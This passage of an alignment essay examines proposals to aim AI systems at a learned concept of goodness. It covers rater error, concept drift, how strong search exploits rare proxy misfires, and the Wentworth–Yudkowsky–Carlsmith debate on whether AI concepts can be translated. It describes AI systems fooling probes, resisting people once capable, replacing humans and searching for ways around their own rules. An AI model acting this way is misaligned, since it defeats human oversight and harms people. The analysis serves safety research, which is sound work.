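With 20 labelled cases, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that the raters misjudged none, in which case both concepts fit perfectly. With 200 cases, the chance is about 1 in 28,000. More labels of the same kind therefore make the search more likely to end at the raters' approval. This is why Wentworth's first proposal needed data that wasn't too good.

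Real training data can also reward behavior its makers presumably didn't intend. Bhalla and colleagues found that Dolci, a widely used collection of preferred and rejected answers, includes preferred answers that comply with unsafe requests. Their Llama model scored lower on safety after training on these preferences.

Byrnes's plan has a similar difficulty. Activations that occur when somebody in a video says "human flourishing" might represent flourishing or a person saying those words. He suggests checking when else these activations occur and what they connect to.

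For moral labels, a better check would use cases in which goodness and raters' approval differ. Researchers could write stories with a hidden harm and tell only one of two groups of raters about it. A concept that matched the informed group's judgments couldn't simply be "what uninformed raters approve of". It could still be "what informed raters approve of", but supporters of response-dependence might say that goodness is whatever sufficiently informed raters approve of.

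### When the system keeps learning

Byrnes's concept of human flourishing is a bundle of associations, such as health, friendship, freedom and having a human body. These usually go together today, but new technology could separate them. If people altered themselves until they no longer seemed human, a system built to value "human flourishing" might try to stop them. Byrnes's plan doesn't control which associations the system would keep.

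In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI*, Byrnes argues that the system wouldn't redefine its goal to make it easier, because it would judge that plan by its present values. Similarly, somebody who loves the moon wouldn't choose to believe that the moon is a paper circle taped to the ceiling, because the paper circle isn't what they love.

A commenter objected that the same mechanism can protect mistakes. Someone who wants the moon but knows it only as a white disc overhead may be satisfied with a paper disc. If told that the real moon is a huge distant rock, they will judge that advice by the same values that made the paper disc good enough. Byrnes answered that people can care about things they can't perceive. He is right, but engineers would have to attach the value after the system's concept of goodness became detailed enough and before the system became capable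 enough to resist them.

There is a little evidence on how stable such concepts are. Prasad and colleagues took their training rewards from a frozen copy of the original model, partly so that the model in training couldn't learn to fool the probes. The probes that scored corrections worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's. But the model had trained for only 360 steps on one skill, a much smaller change than learning a new science. Wentworth suggests repeating the retargeting regularly during training, which could help as long as engineers can alter the system.

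### What strong search does to a good approximation

Even a stable concept will only approximate goodness, and the approximation can get worse when a system searches for the highest-scoring option. Write V for the true value of an option, E for the error and P for the proxy score, meaning the score that the system's concept gives it:

P = V + E

Suppose that V and E are independent, both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of 0, and the variance of E is a quarter of the variance of V. If the variance of V is 1, the expected value of an option with a known score is:

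E[V | P] = P × 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8P

An option with a score of 5 therefore has an expected value of 4. The score overestimates the option's value because high scores come partly from luck, but options with higher scores are still better on average.

This changes if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose that for one option in 1,000, the concept's error is equally likely to be anywhere between −50 and 50, and that all other errors are as before.

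| Proxy score | Expected value with normal errors | Expected value with rare misfires |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 4.8 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 5.6 | 0.0 |

Almost no option is good enough to deserve a score of 7, so nearly all the options that get one are misfires. A misfire is on average worth no more than a randomly chosen option, so a system that picks one has gained nothing by searching. If the system chooses the highest-scoring of 100 options, it picks a misfire about 5% of the time. If it chooses from 10,000, it does so about 99% of the time. An ordinary test wouldn't reveal the problem, because the concept works well on 999 options out of 1,000.

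A probe for goodness could easily have errors of this kind. It is trained on activations from ordinary stories about theft, kindness and so on. These examples don't determine how it should score activations unlike any of them, but a strong search will look for high scores there too. Image classifiers have the same weakness. Adding a carefully chosen pattern of static to a picture of a gorilla can make a classifier label it a school bus, even though people still recognise the gorilla.

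Only experiments can show how soon such errors appear. Prasad and colleagues used their probes to choose among up to 256 attempted corrections for each false claim. As the number of attempts grew, the share that Gemini judged successful kept rising. But a powerful planner would consider far more options, and might consider much stranger ones.

### If an AI's concepts can't be translated

All of these proposals assume that human concepts have counterparts inside an AI system. In 2024, Wentworth compared his views with those of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. Wentworth guessed that their main difference was that Yudkowsky rejects this assumption, and he worked out what would follow if Yudkowsky were right.

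Engineers couldn't give such a system human values or make it follow instructions as people meant them, because it would have no way to represent those values or meanings faithfully. If it cared about "humans", it would care about its own version of the concept, and it might replace us with something that fitted this version better and took fewer resources. Probes would find only loose correlations that broke down in new situations. Wentworth thinks a 99% probability of catastrophe would be reasonable in such a world, but he gives only about a 10 to 20% chance that Yudkowsky is right about this.

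Yudkowsky's reply was less extreme than this picture. He wouldn't be surprised if an AI had a recognisable concept of an electron. He expects larger differences between human and AI concepts about action, and the largest in concepts that depend on how a mind itself works. For example, "easy to understand" might have no counterpart in a system with no sense of effort. He thinks human values also depend on how our minds work.

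One reader objected that an AI has to predict people, and can do this more efficiently if it represents what they are trying to achieve. Similarly, it's easier to predict students' mistakes in mathematics if you know the right answer. This is a good reason to expect language models to represent human values to some extent. But people often act against the values they profess, so a concept that helps predict them isn't necessarily one anybody would choose as a goal.

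Yudkowsky suspected that more of the disagreement was about whether an AI that had an adequate concept of goodness could be reliably aimed at it. He doubts that current methods could do this. Wentworth agrees that ordinary training can't, and places some of his hope in retargeting the search.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, gave a more hopeful view in a talk in December 2025. Models trained on human writing have concepts of good and bad available from the start, and he thinks results such as emergent misalignment suggest that training can draw on them. Pessimists often compare AI training with natural selection, which favoured creatures that passed on their genes but didn't make them care about doing so. Carlsmith points out that, unlike these models, those creatures generally had no concept of genetic fitness that could become a motive. He still finds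 it plausible that AI systems will end up with strange motives.

He also denies that strange motives would inevitably lead to disaster. He thinks the usual argument assumes a system that takes over the world and then pushes its values to an extreme, and that people shouldn't build such a system even if its concept of goodness seems excellent. He would rather have AI systems that follow instructions safely and refuse to do certain things. An honest person, for example, doesn't lie, but also doesn't search for the most honest possible action or try to minimise the number of lies in the world. Somebody with a slightly different concept of honesty might still be safe to deal with.

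A concept used this way only has to filter out bad actions, which is easier than identifying the best one. But search can defeat a filter too. If a filter wrongly passes one harmful plan in 1,000, a system that considers 10,000 harmful plans will find about ten that get through. Carlsmith accepts that a system intent on some distant outcome might look for ways around its own rules, so the filter would also have to block most of the nearby alternatives. He isn't convinced this would be very hard.
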